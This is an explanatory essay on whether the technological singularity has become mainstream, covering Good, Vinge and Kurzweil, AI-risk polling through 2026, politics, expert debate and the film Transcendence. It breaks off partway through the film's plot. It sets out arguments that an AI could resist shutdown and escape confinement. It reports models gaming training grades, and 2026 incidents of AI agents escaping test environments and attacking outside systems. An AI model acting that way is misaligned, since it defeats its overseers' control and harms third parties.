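# Has the singularity become a mainstream idea, and how do popular films shape public understanding of AI risk?

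## What is the singularity, and what do researchers mean by AI risk?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving machine intelligence makes change too fast for people to predict or control. Scientists discussed versions of the idea from the 1950s, and science-fiction writers built stories on it. After 2005 it reached a wider public through a bestselling book, press coverage and films such as *Transcendence* (2014). Research on AI risk is a separate but overlapping subject that covers the harm artificial intelligence could do, with or without a singularity, and how to prevent that harm.

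Whether the singularity has become a mainstream idea depends on what one measures. People may recognise the word, believe that the event is coming, or understand a risk well enough to explain how it would arise and apply that reasoning to a new case. A filmgoer who expects killer robots may recognise the word and believe the event is coming without understanding the risk. The question is harder to answer because the word has had several meanings for most of its history.

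### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The core argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often quote the passage without this proviso. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) leaves it out, although MIRI works on the problem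 of keeping such machines under control.

Good was more hopeful than this may suggest. He opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But in a 1959 report, quoted in Muehlhauser's (2012) short history of the idea, he had already described the explosion and left open whether utopia or human extermination would follow. Muehlhauser also quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected the machines at some stage "to take control". Good wrongly thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and he found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made the point about runaway design.

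The word "singularity" has a separate origin in a conversation recalled by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned the phrase into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Past that point, he expected existing models of the future to stop working. Vinge thought science-fiction writers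 had noticed this first, because they extrapolate for a living and kept running into "an opaque wall" a few decades ahead. He also predicted that the idea would become "a commonplace" as the event drew nearer.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to make the singularity a mainstream idea. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argued that progress grows exponentially. He estimated that its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He also expected people to merge with the machines and so not be left behind. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* gave his date for the singularity as around 2045 and noted that the book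 was at the top of Amazon's science bestsellers.

### Three meanings of one word

By 2007, these writers' differences had become a nuisance to people working on the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000 to study smarter-than-human AI. He sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

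Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean accelerating progress. Each technology helps build the next, so change speeds up. In the strong version of this idea, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Kurzweil concedes that an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Mathematically, he says, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and history only appears to break because people whose own minds have not yet sped up see it from a limited standpoint.

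Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. The core claim is that minds better than ours would make the future stranger than new gadgets could. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything past that point. Predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing chess as well as it does, and the same would hold for a superhuman mind acting in the world.

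The singularity in Good's sense, which is also Yudkowsky's, is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which an AI improves AI design, which yields a better designer, and so on. Progress need not follow a steady exponential. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, an endless series of redesigns would fit into two years, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2. Real machines would hit physical limits first, as Yudkowsky grants, and whether each round would get shorter is disputed. Vinding objects in *When Machines Improve Machines* that a large system of people, tools and software already designs machines, rather than any single mind, and that a cleverer component need not speed up the whole system. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* accepts the feedback but splits it into loops for software, chip technology and chip production.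 The software loop has the shortest delays, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires new factories.

The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's computing trends past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 is making the kind of prediction that the event horizon claim rules out, and is assuming a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break. The original texts don't separate the claims this neatly. In his paper, Vinge bases his date on the trend in computer hardware, takes the idea of runaway improvement from Good, and then declares the result unknowable.

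Some people accept one part of the singularity idea and reject another. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a review of the debate for a London think tank, reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence as a next evolutionary step, but denies that there will be any break in history. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, this step would matter no more than earlier ones in which complex systems emerged. A poll that asked only about "the singularity" would not distinguish between belief in superintelligence and belief in a historical break.

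### Superintelligence, mind uploading and AI takeover

People confuse the singularity with several related ideas, which matters especially here because films tend to combine them all in one plot.

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Vinge distinguished a weak kind of superhuman mind, which is like a human one but runs much faster, from a strong kind, which thinks better. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably not produce a single human insight. The singularity is an event, and superintelligence could exist without it if the technology arrived slowly and people had time to adapt.

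Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer. It is the central plot device of *Transcendence*, but Good's argument doesn't require it. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) describes a dispute over whether it is possible. The biologist P. Z. Myers said it could not work, and the Institute's media director, Michael Anissimov, replied that Myers had only ruled out scanning a live brain with current technology.

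An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, and no longer people, control what happens to humanity. It may or may not kill anyone. Vinge thought that physical extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and invited readers to consider the ways in which people treat animals. Takeover is also no part of the definition of a singularity. Eden separates a singularity of artificial minds, which writers usually present as a threat, from one in which people enhance themselves, which they usually present as a triumph. Somebody who looks forward to "the singularity" and somebody who dreads it may have different events in mind. (Enhancement has its own worries. Vinge had hoped it would be the clearly safer road, and gave that up after, among other things, a reviewer pointed out that it could create "a rather sinister elite".)

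### The argument for takeover risk

Researchers who worry about AI takeover mostly rely on a four-step argument. The steps don't include accelerating progress, and an intelligence explosion would make the last step easier but isn't necessary for it.

1. A capable AI system pursues goals. This need only mean what it means for a chess program, which picks moves that lead towards winning. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions the starting point. The picture of one rational agent with a purpose comes from an idealised model of human decision makers, and very capable AI could instead take the form of many separate services, each doing a bounded job. The usual answer is that people will pay for systems that carry long tasks through on their own, so developers will build agents whether or not they have to.

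2. Training may not give the system the goals that its makers intended. Developers reward behaviour that scores well, and the score is only a stand-in for what they want: a system that learns from people's ratings can learn to please the raters. The name for the result is misalignment, an AI's pursuing goals other than those its makers or users intended. Greater intelligence would not automatically repair it. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", on which more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The objection is that this concerns all possible minds, and developers do not pick from those at random. They train on human writing, test the results and correct what they find, so they may come close enough. That reply is only as good as the tests.

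3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after a shutdown. A system that schedules deliveries can do it better with more computing power, and cannot do it at all once somebody has switched it off. So an AI could resist shutdown although nobody gave it a wish to survive. The harm to people could be incidental: the Singularity Institute's newsletter describes AI displacing civilisation as a side effect of using up things we need, such as carbon, oxygen or physical space. Eden notes that the best-known version of the self-preservation claim, by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, rests on several assumptions. A system with a modest task and a deadline would gain little from seizing anything, and designers might manage to build one that is indifferent to being off.

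4. A sufficiently capable system could succeed. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Eric Drexler had argued in the 1980s that physical confinement or built-in rules could make such machines safe to use. Vinge answered that rules strict enough for safety would also make the machine weaker, so competitors would build the less restricted kind. A different objection comes from the writer Kevin Kelly, whose exchange with Anissimov the same newsletter summarises. Thinking faster does not make cells metabolise faster, and an AI that needs the results of experiments has to wait for them like anyone else. Anissimov replied that it could run many experiments at once and get more out of each.

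The risk that researchers describe does not depend on malice. The Singularity Institute's summary, under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", attributes the danger to competition for scarce resources and describes robot rebellion as science fiction. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* calls Hollywood's spontaneously evil machines "just silly" but takes the problem of wrong objectives seriously. The machine doesn't need to be conscious either, because, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out, chess programs already pursue goals intelligently without consciousness. Nor does it need a humanlike body, since it could affect the world by persuading people or operating other machines.

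The conclusion depends on all four steps, so doubts about each one compound. A reader who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the conclusion about a 41 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A reader who gives each step an even chance ends up at about 6 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why informed people can agree on most of the reasoning and still be far apart on the conclusion. Asking people which step they doubt, if any, may therefore test their understanding in a way that asking whether they are worried cannot.

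### What else "AI risk" can mean

People also use "AI risk" for harms besides takeover, most of which don't require superintelligence. One is misuse, where somebody uses a working system for fraud, cyberattacks, surveillance or making weapons. Another is job loss, which Vinge expected as an early symptom of the approaching singularity, with automation taking over higher and higher levels of work. A third is bias, as when a hiring system that has learned from past decisions repeats the discrimination in them. The term also covers accidents, false information and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments.

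Existential risk is a narrower category that covers only human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophe that killed 90 percent of people would not count if the survivors could recover. Takeover is the usual AI example, though misuse could also qualify if the weapon were destructive enough. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of losing a job, a faked video or human extinction, and the pollster cannot tell which from that answer alone.

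### Frames, and the institute that changed its name

What people take from a message about AI also depends on its frame, the storyline used to present the issue, such as progress or runaway science. *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a commentary from the Boston public broadcaster GBH, calls the singularity science fiction and "an Artificial Problem", and asks readers to keep their fantasies in check. Its supporting claim, that nobody had yet made anything as intelligent as an amoeba, was about the machines of the day and is much less convincing now. The frame can persist even when the claim is outdated, because a reader who thinks of the subject as fiction has little reason to look at the argument about goals and resources.

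The Singularity Institute's own name caused similar confusion. A 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, describes a possible supporter who sent the Institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves. The summary didn't mention accelerating change, and the Institute's staff had no firm view on it; they were concerned with the intelligence explosion. The post said most people associated the word with accelerating change because of the success of Kurzweil's book. It suggested replacements such as "The Center for AI Safety", but said that a new name within the year was very unlikely. The story is thin evidence about the public, and one commenter complained that the Institute was considering an expensive change on "mere anecdote".

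The name changed soon anyway, for a more mundane reason. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Institute had run since 2006. The Institute agreed to change its name as part of the sale. In its announcement, MIRI (2013), it said that the change was meant to avoid confusion between the two brands and that its mission remained the same. It chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after market research in which researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The announcement does not cite the reputation of the word "singularity" as a reason for the change. It says that staff and supporters were fond of the old name, though the earlier post suggests that at least some of them were ready to let it go.

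## Has the singularity become a mainstream idea?

An institute founded to study smarter-than-human AI removed the word "singularity" from its name in 2013. Since then, the ideas behind the word have reached far more people. How mainstream they are depends on the test used: whether people know the word or believe the associated claims, whether governments and political parties act on those claims, and whether experts consider them respectable.

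By late 2026, the claims associated with the singularity had spread much further than the word itself, which most of the people involved don't use. Most Americans told pollsters they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, a US senator had proposed banning superintelligence, and well-known researchers were disputing how soon an intelligence explosion might come. But only about a fifth of Americans seem to hold the strong form of the belief, and few voters had ranked AI among their top issues.

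### Recognition of the word

The most direct evidence is more than three years old. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reports an April 2023 survey of 2,203 US adults, conducted a few months after the release of ChatGPT. About two in five said they were aware of the concept of "AI singularity". Three in five had seen, heard or read at least something about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any intellectual task that people can. Two thirds said they had never used an AI tool, so more people said they were aware of the singularity than said they had used an AI tool.

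Two in five is probably too high, because people tend to overstate what they have heard of and the survey did not require anyone to explain the term. Morning Consult also uses an odd definition of the singularity, the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. This is close to the usual definition of superintelligence and leaves out accelerating progress, the failure of prediction and the feedback loop. Someone who had read one alarming article about ChatGPT could reasonably have said they had heard of the singularity.

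Familiarity with AI in general has grown. In 2015 the Monmouth University Poll found that 70 percent of Americans had heard the term "artificial intelligence", though only 12 percent had heard a lot about recent developments. The polling company YouGov found that 27 percent had heard a lot about AI in 2022, 41 percent in 2023 and 46 percent in a later survey. We can't tell from a single poll whether familiarity with the term "singularity" has also grown. The major polls of 2025 and 2026 did not use the word, and instead asked whether AI would "destroy humanity" or threaten "human survival". Pollsters prefer terms that respondents already understand, so their choice is weak evidence that "singularity" is still a specialist term.

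### How many people believe that AI could destroy humanity?

The most widely repeated figure of September 2026 was the 63 percent of polled US adults who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. It comes from an online poll of 2,064 adults that the London research firm Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Without the last group, the total is 37 percent.

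The 17 percent is the better measure of belief, because only those respondents made a prediction. "Moderate risk" could mean a 2 percent chance to one respondent and a 40 percent chance to another, and the answer options set no date. A person can sensibly call a 2 percent chance of extinction a moderate or even large risk while thinking that extinction will almost certainly not happen. News reports blurred the difference between rating a risk and making a prediction. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* presented an estimate of risk as a fear, and Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the same numbers, described 63 percent of Americans as believing in the likelihood of an AI apocalypse.

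Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll asked a softer question and got a higher number. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were worried that AI might one day endanger humanity's survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's report *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, and the poll's phrase "could potentially threaten" describes only a possibility.

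Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults in October 2025 about a much stronger claim, that AI *will* destroy humanity at some point. Twenty percent called this very likely and 34 percent somewhat likely, for a total of 53 percent after rounding. The format may have raised this number by making people with no opinion choose an answer. The published answers add up to 100 percent without a "not sure" category, whereas 13 percent had chosen "not sure" on the previous question, about AI's effect on humanity as a whole. In the same block of questions, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24 percent of the sample must have called both predictions likely, although the two are hard to reconcile.

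*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), written for the magazine The Argument, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026 in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is about half the Yahoo/YouGov figure from seven months earlier, but the gap is not good evidence that belief halved, because the polls covered different populations and worded the claim differently.

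Even the choice between "AI" and "technology" in a survey question may affect the answers. In 2023 YouGov found that 46 percent of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. In a separate survey YouGov asked about *a technology* causing it, and 41 percent were concerned. The second number should be at least as large, because AI is a technology. The surveys were taken at different times, so part of the gap may be a real change in opinion, but naming AI probably also brings a particular danger to mind.

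| Poll of Americans | What it measured | Total | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% | 19% "very concerned" |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | 20% "very likely" |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Likelihood of extinction because of AI (registered voters) | 27% | not given |
| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63%, or 37% without "moderate" | 17% "almost certain" |
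| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | 38% "very concerned" |

The rises and falls in the totals don't show a meaningful trend. The last column is more useful. "Very likely" and "almost certain" drew 20 and 17 percent in polls that were taken almost a year apart and had little else in common. About a fifth of American adults therefore seem to expect AI to destroy humanity, and a much larger group won't rule it out. The two "very concerned" figures, 19 percent in 2023 and 38 percent in 2026, hint at a real rise, but some of the difference must be because Quinnipiac asked about a milder possibility.

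A better-designed question would give a time limit, so that all respondents at least consider the same period. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50.

### Which danger people have in mind

People can believe that AI threatens humanity without believing in the singularity. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll taken on 16 to 18 September in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to do it. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac's 33 percent leaves out everyone who fears both but fears human misuse more.

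The 73 percent therefore mixes at least two beliefs. One is the researchers' takeover argument or something like it. The other is that a terrorist or hostile government will get hold of a very dangerous tool. People could believe that about any powerful technology, even without superintelligence or runaway self-improvement.

Claims about AI's intelligence are also widely accepted. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 64 percent thought it likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and 60 percent thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. In 2023, seven in ten adults told Morning Consult that existing tools were capable of achieving AGI, a stronger claim than most researchers would have accepted at the time. None of these questions tested belief in Good's feedback loop. A majority may well believe in that too, but expecting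 machines to become very clever is not evidence of that belief.

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't consider it a top issue. Jain found that only 6 percent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Of the 27 percent who thought extinction likely, nearly all (25 percent of all voters) left AI off the list. They may not really believe it, or they may believe it but think voting wouldn't change anything or expect it to happen long after the next election. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations. YouGov also found in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. In August 2025, when YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people name up to three likely causes, 55 percent picked nuclear war and 34 percent climate change.

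Answers about what to do also depend on wording. Politico's respondents favoured a pause in developing more advanced AI over continued development by 48 to 31 percent. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, including slowing down, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The claim that half of Americans want a pause therefore depends on offering no middle option. Support for some restraint is broad in both polls, and 86 percent in the Quinnipiac poll would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

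### Outside the United States

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico. The Ukrainian news site Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. On average, 12 percent thought it almost certain, compared with 17 percent of Americans. Between 22 and 33 percent thought the risk very low or nonexistent. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, and was higher than support for carrying on in every country.

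This is the best international evidence because the wording stayed the same, but the countries are all rich and Western, and attitudes differ elsewhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup's global survey found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Gallup calls the unusual pessimism of wealthy countries the "Paradox of the Worried West". Wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of what AI will do to the future, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

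People can feel positive about AI and still see a risk of extinction, so the Gallup result doesn't contradict Politico's. But it does make "the public fears AI" a poor summary of world opinion.

### Governments and parties

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent US senator from Vermont, proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. Blaze Media reports that President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the AI race. Of everything politicians did that autumn, this bill comes closest to acting on the singularity argument, because a ban on superintelligence makes sense only if someone might otherwise build it.

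The issue has drawn an unusual coalition. Common Dreams describes a Washington event, "The Pro-Human Assembly", headlined by Sanders and Steve Bannon, a far-right former adviser to Trump. Their concerns go well beyond AI takeover. Sanders used much of his speech to attack the few very rich people who make the decisions about AI. A House candidate quoted by Common Dreams called for a pause because even a 5 percent chance of a bioweapon, of authoritarians entrenching their power, or of a rogue AI hacker wrecking the economy would be too high. Only the last of these dangers involves an AI acting on its own.

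Voters are less divided by party over AI risk than one might expect. In the Politico results, grouped by 2024 presidential vote, 61 percent of voters on the right and 72 percent on the left saw at least a moderate risk, and 17 percent of each group thought destruction almost certain. The gap was wider on policy, with 44 percent on the right and 58 percent on the left supporting a pause. According to Irtafax, nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Earlier in the year, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had called the lack of polarisation striking, and he argued in a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center that either party could gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach. Neither had done so by March, when The Washington Times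 (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which voters trusted neither party to handle AI.

The White House rejected the ban but adopted the term "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump also issued an executive order that day telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

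So official American usage now applies "superintelligence" to all AI, including systems that nobody thinks exceed human ability. The government has adopted the word without the claim behind it. This also makes future polls harder to interpret, because someone who has heard the word from the government may have an ordinary chatbot in mind. The accord's measures are real, but a government could want safety teams and auditors because of familiar problems such as fraud or hacking.

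The link between expert warnings and official policy is more explicit in Europe. In a September speech to the European Parliament, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen backed a more cautious approach to the most powerful models and invited the leading laboratories to talks. She said that if the people developing the technology are clear, Europe should be too. Digi24 points out that this was awkward for the European Union, which had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI development.

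### What experts now argue about

In 2012 an AI researcher could look at the Singularity Institute's summary of its work and take it for an offshoot of Kurzweil's forecasts. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a lecture audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries about misalignment, as models are learning to game the grading in their training. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural network research, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Forbes Australia (2026) reported both warnings in *'Sock puppets'*.

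Other experts reject that picture but take parts of it seriously. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the automation of AI research, the first step in Good's feedback loop, but don't assume that the loop ends in superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to be set by how quickly people and organisations change. Their disagreement with Christiano and Hinton is partly about whether that gap will close. If skill at mathematics and code carries over to judgement about open-ended problems, the loop is less likely to stall.

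In a November debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Erdil expects a longer wait than many colleagues, but this estimate is still five years earlier than Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, though the comparison is loose because the two events differ. In 2012, a 20 percent chance of such an explosion within little more than two years would have sounded extreme from almost anyone.

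Some industry leaders even use the word "singularity". In a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that life so far was less strange than one might have expected. He describes smooth exponential progress in which each wonder soon becomes routine, which is much closer to Kurzweil's meaning of the word than to Vinge's. Altman, whose company sells AI, also has a commercial interest in presenting the idea in this comforting way.

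The views of a few prominent people can't establish what most AI researchers think, but they do show that the subject has become respectable. Opponents of the strong view now answer it with probabilities and alternative mechanisms, whereas GBH's commentary in 2015 could simply call it science fiction.

### Why did concern rise in 2026?

The usual explanations are the products themselves, the summer's security incidents, and the warnings from people inside AI companies. Their timing differs, which makes their effects slightly easier to tell apart.

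Americans were turning against AI well before the summer. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that over the same months, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share expecting it to harm education rose from 54 to 64 percent. In late September, after the summer's incidents and warnings, the figure for daily life was 53 percent, so any fear those events caused did not show up in answers to this question.

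Answers to other repeated questions changed less. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 50 percent a year earlier, a change small enough to be sampling error. Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37 percent chose and which may hide some of the shift that Quinnipiac found. Gallup (2026), in its survey series with Bentley University, found that Americans' views of AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years, with the sharpest change among young adults.

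Opinion warmed during those two years even as ChatGPT and its rivals spread, which suggests that people don't simply dislike AI more the more they see of it. Bad experiences don't seem to explain the worry either. Among people who had used chatbots, 85 percent told Yahoo/YouGov that they found them helpful, and just 15 percent described their experience as mostly negative. Yet 47 percent of all adults in that survey expected AI to be mostly bad for humanity, and 10 percent mostly good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the release for the March survey, also describes rising use alongside souring opinion, and "Gen Z" as the group most pessimistic about jobs. Fear for jobs seems to explain the general souring better than annoyance with the products does, though the products made that fear plausible.

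None of these findings are about human survival, on which there is less polling evidence. In 2025 YouGov repeated its question about AI ending the human race and found that concern had risen since March of that year, so this worry was also growing before the summer of 2026. But the polls of September 2026, when many pollsters were asking about it, used new wordings, so their results can't be compared with earlier ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of Americans that used the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July, but the second round closed on 19 July, shortly before the worst of the news.

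That news began on 30 July. Between then and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests; Anthropic (2026) describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Kommersant also recounts how OpenAI's agents worked together during tests to escape their restricted environment and attack the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before that summer, the fourth step of the takeover argument, that a capable system could succeed, rested largely on thought experiments such as Vinge's prisoner. The incidents fell far short of a takeover, but they were examples of AI systems escaping the environments their makers meant to keep them in.

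Within days, current and former Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Kommersant adds that Amodei feared a swarm of runaway models could take over the internet within six to twelve months, and that Altman had ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026 because of safety. Public First conducted its poll for Politico during these events. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also appeared in a week of warnings.

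It is unclear whether warnings from AI companies can persuade a public that distrusts them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But an executive who says the product is dangerous is arguing against the company's apparent interest, and people may find that more believable than reassurance. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, a Romanian account of the Politico poll, reports that the public regards researchers' warnings as genuine. Distrustful people could also take the cynical view that talk of terrible power is good advertising.

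Worries about jobs and daily life most likely soured public opinion by the spring, and the incidents and warnings most likely turned attention to survival in September, though the second claim is an inference from timing. The incidents made the warnings credible, and the warnings in turn publicized the incidents, so their effects would be hard to separate even with perfect polling. The evidence is better for politicians, since von der Leyen gave the developers' own statements as the reason for acting.

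### Did the idea spread under other names?

There is a good case that the singularity did become mainstream, but under other names. People now discuss much of what Vinge wrote about in 1993 as superintelligence, AGI and AI risk. Sanders's bill concerns the machine that Good described. The newspaper Kommersant explains to general readers that advanced models have already shown an ability to improve themselves recursively, which is Good's central idea, without using the word "singularity".

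Different groups have taken up different parts of the idea. The public has taken up the danger rather than the singularity itself, and when made to choose, it worries more about humans than about machines. The White House adopted the word "superintelligence" but applied it very broadly. The feedback loop is debated mostly by researchers and the people who follow them. Kurzweil's accelerating curve still appears in essays like Altman's.

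Polls could test the stronger version of the view cheaply. They would need to ask separately whether AI will speed up its own development, whether that would make the future unpredictable and whether people could keep control. Each question would need a date and a "not sure" option. Yahoo/YouGov's set of predictions comes closest, but it covers control but not AI speeding up its own development, which is supposed to make control difficult. Until such a poll is done, the evidence supports only a narrower claim, that fear of AI destroying humanity has become an ordinary opinion in rich Western countries without most people needing an opinion on the singularity.

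## What did the film Transcendence do for public awareness?

*Transcendence* probably introduced few people to the idea of a singularity, although its main character explains the idea from a stage. Under 1 percent of Americans saw it in a cinema, most critics disliked it, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on opinion. It opened in American cinemas on 18 April 2014, more than twelve years before the polls of September 2026, so it can't account for the recent rise in concern. Its clearest effect came through an article about AI risk that Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote on the occasion of its release. The article received attention for longer than the film did.

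### The plot

In the film, Will Caster, a leading AI researcher played by Johnny Depp, predicts in a lecture that a machine will soon have more analytic power than everyone ever born put together. He asks the audience to imagine that machine with human emotions and self-awareness. "Some scientists refer to this as 'the Singularity'", he says, according to IMDb, but he calls it "Transcendence". His description leaves out runaway change and the idea that we can't predict what follows. A viewer who learned the word "singularity" from Caster learned it as a name for a very clever, conscious machine. Morning Consult's pollsters narrowed the term in a similar way nine years later.

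A group called Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT) attacks several AI laboratories at once, and one member shoots Will with a polonium-laced bullet, leaving him about a month to live. His wife Evelyn and their colleague Max Waters, both scientists, copy his mind into an experimental computer, and the copy keeps running after his body dies. It asks to be connected to the internet. Max doubts that the copy is really Will and wants to switch it off, so Evelyn sends him away. When RIFT tracks her down, she connects the copy by satellite before the attackers can destroy the equipment.

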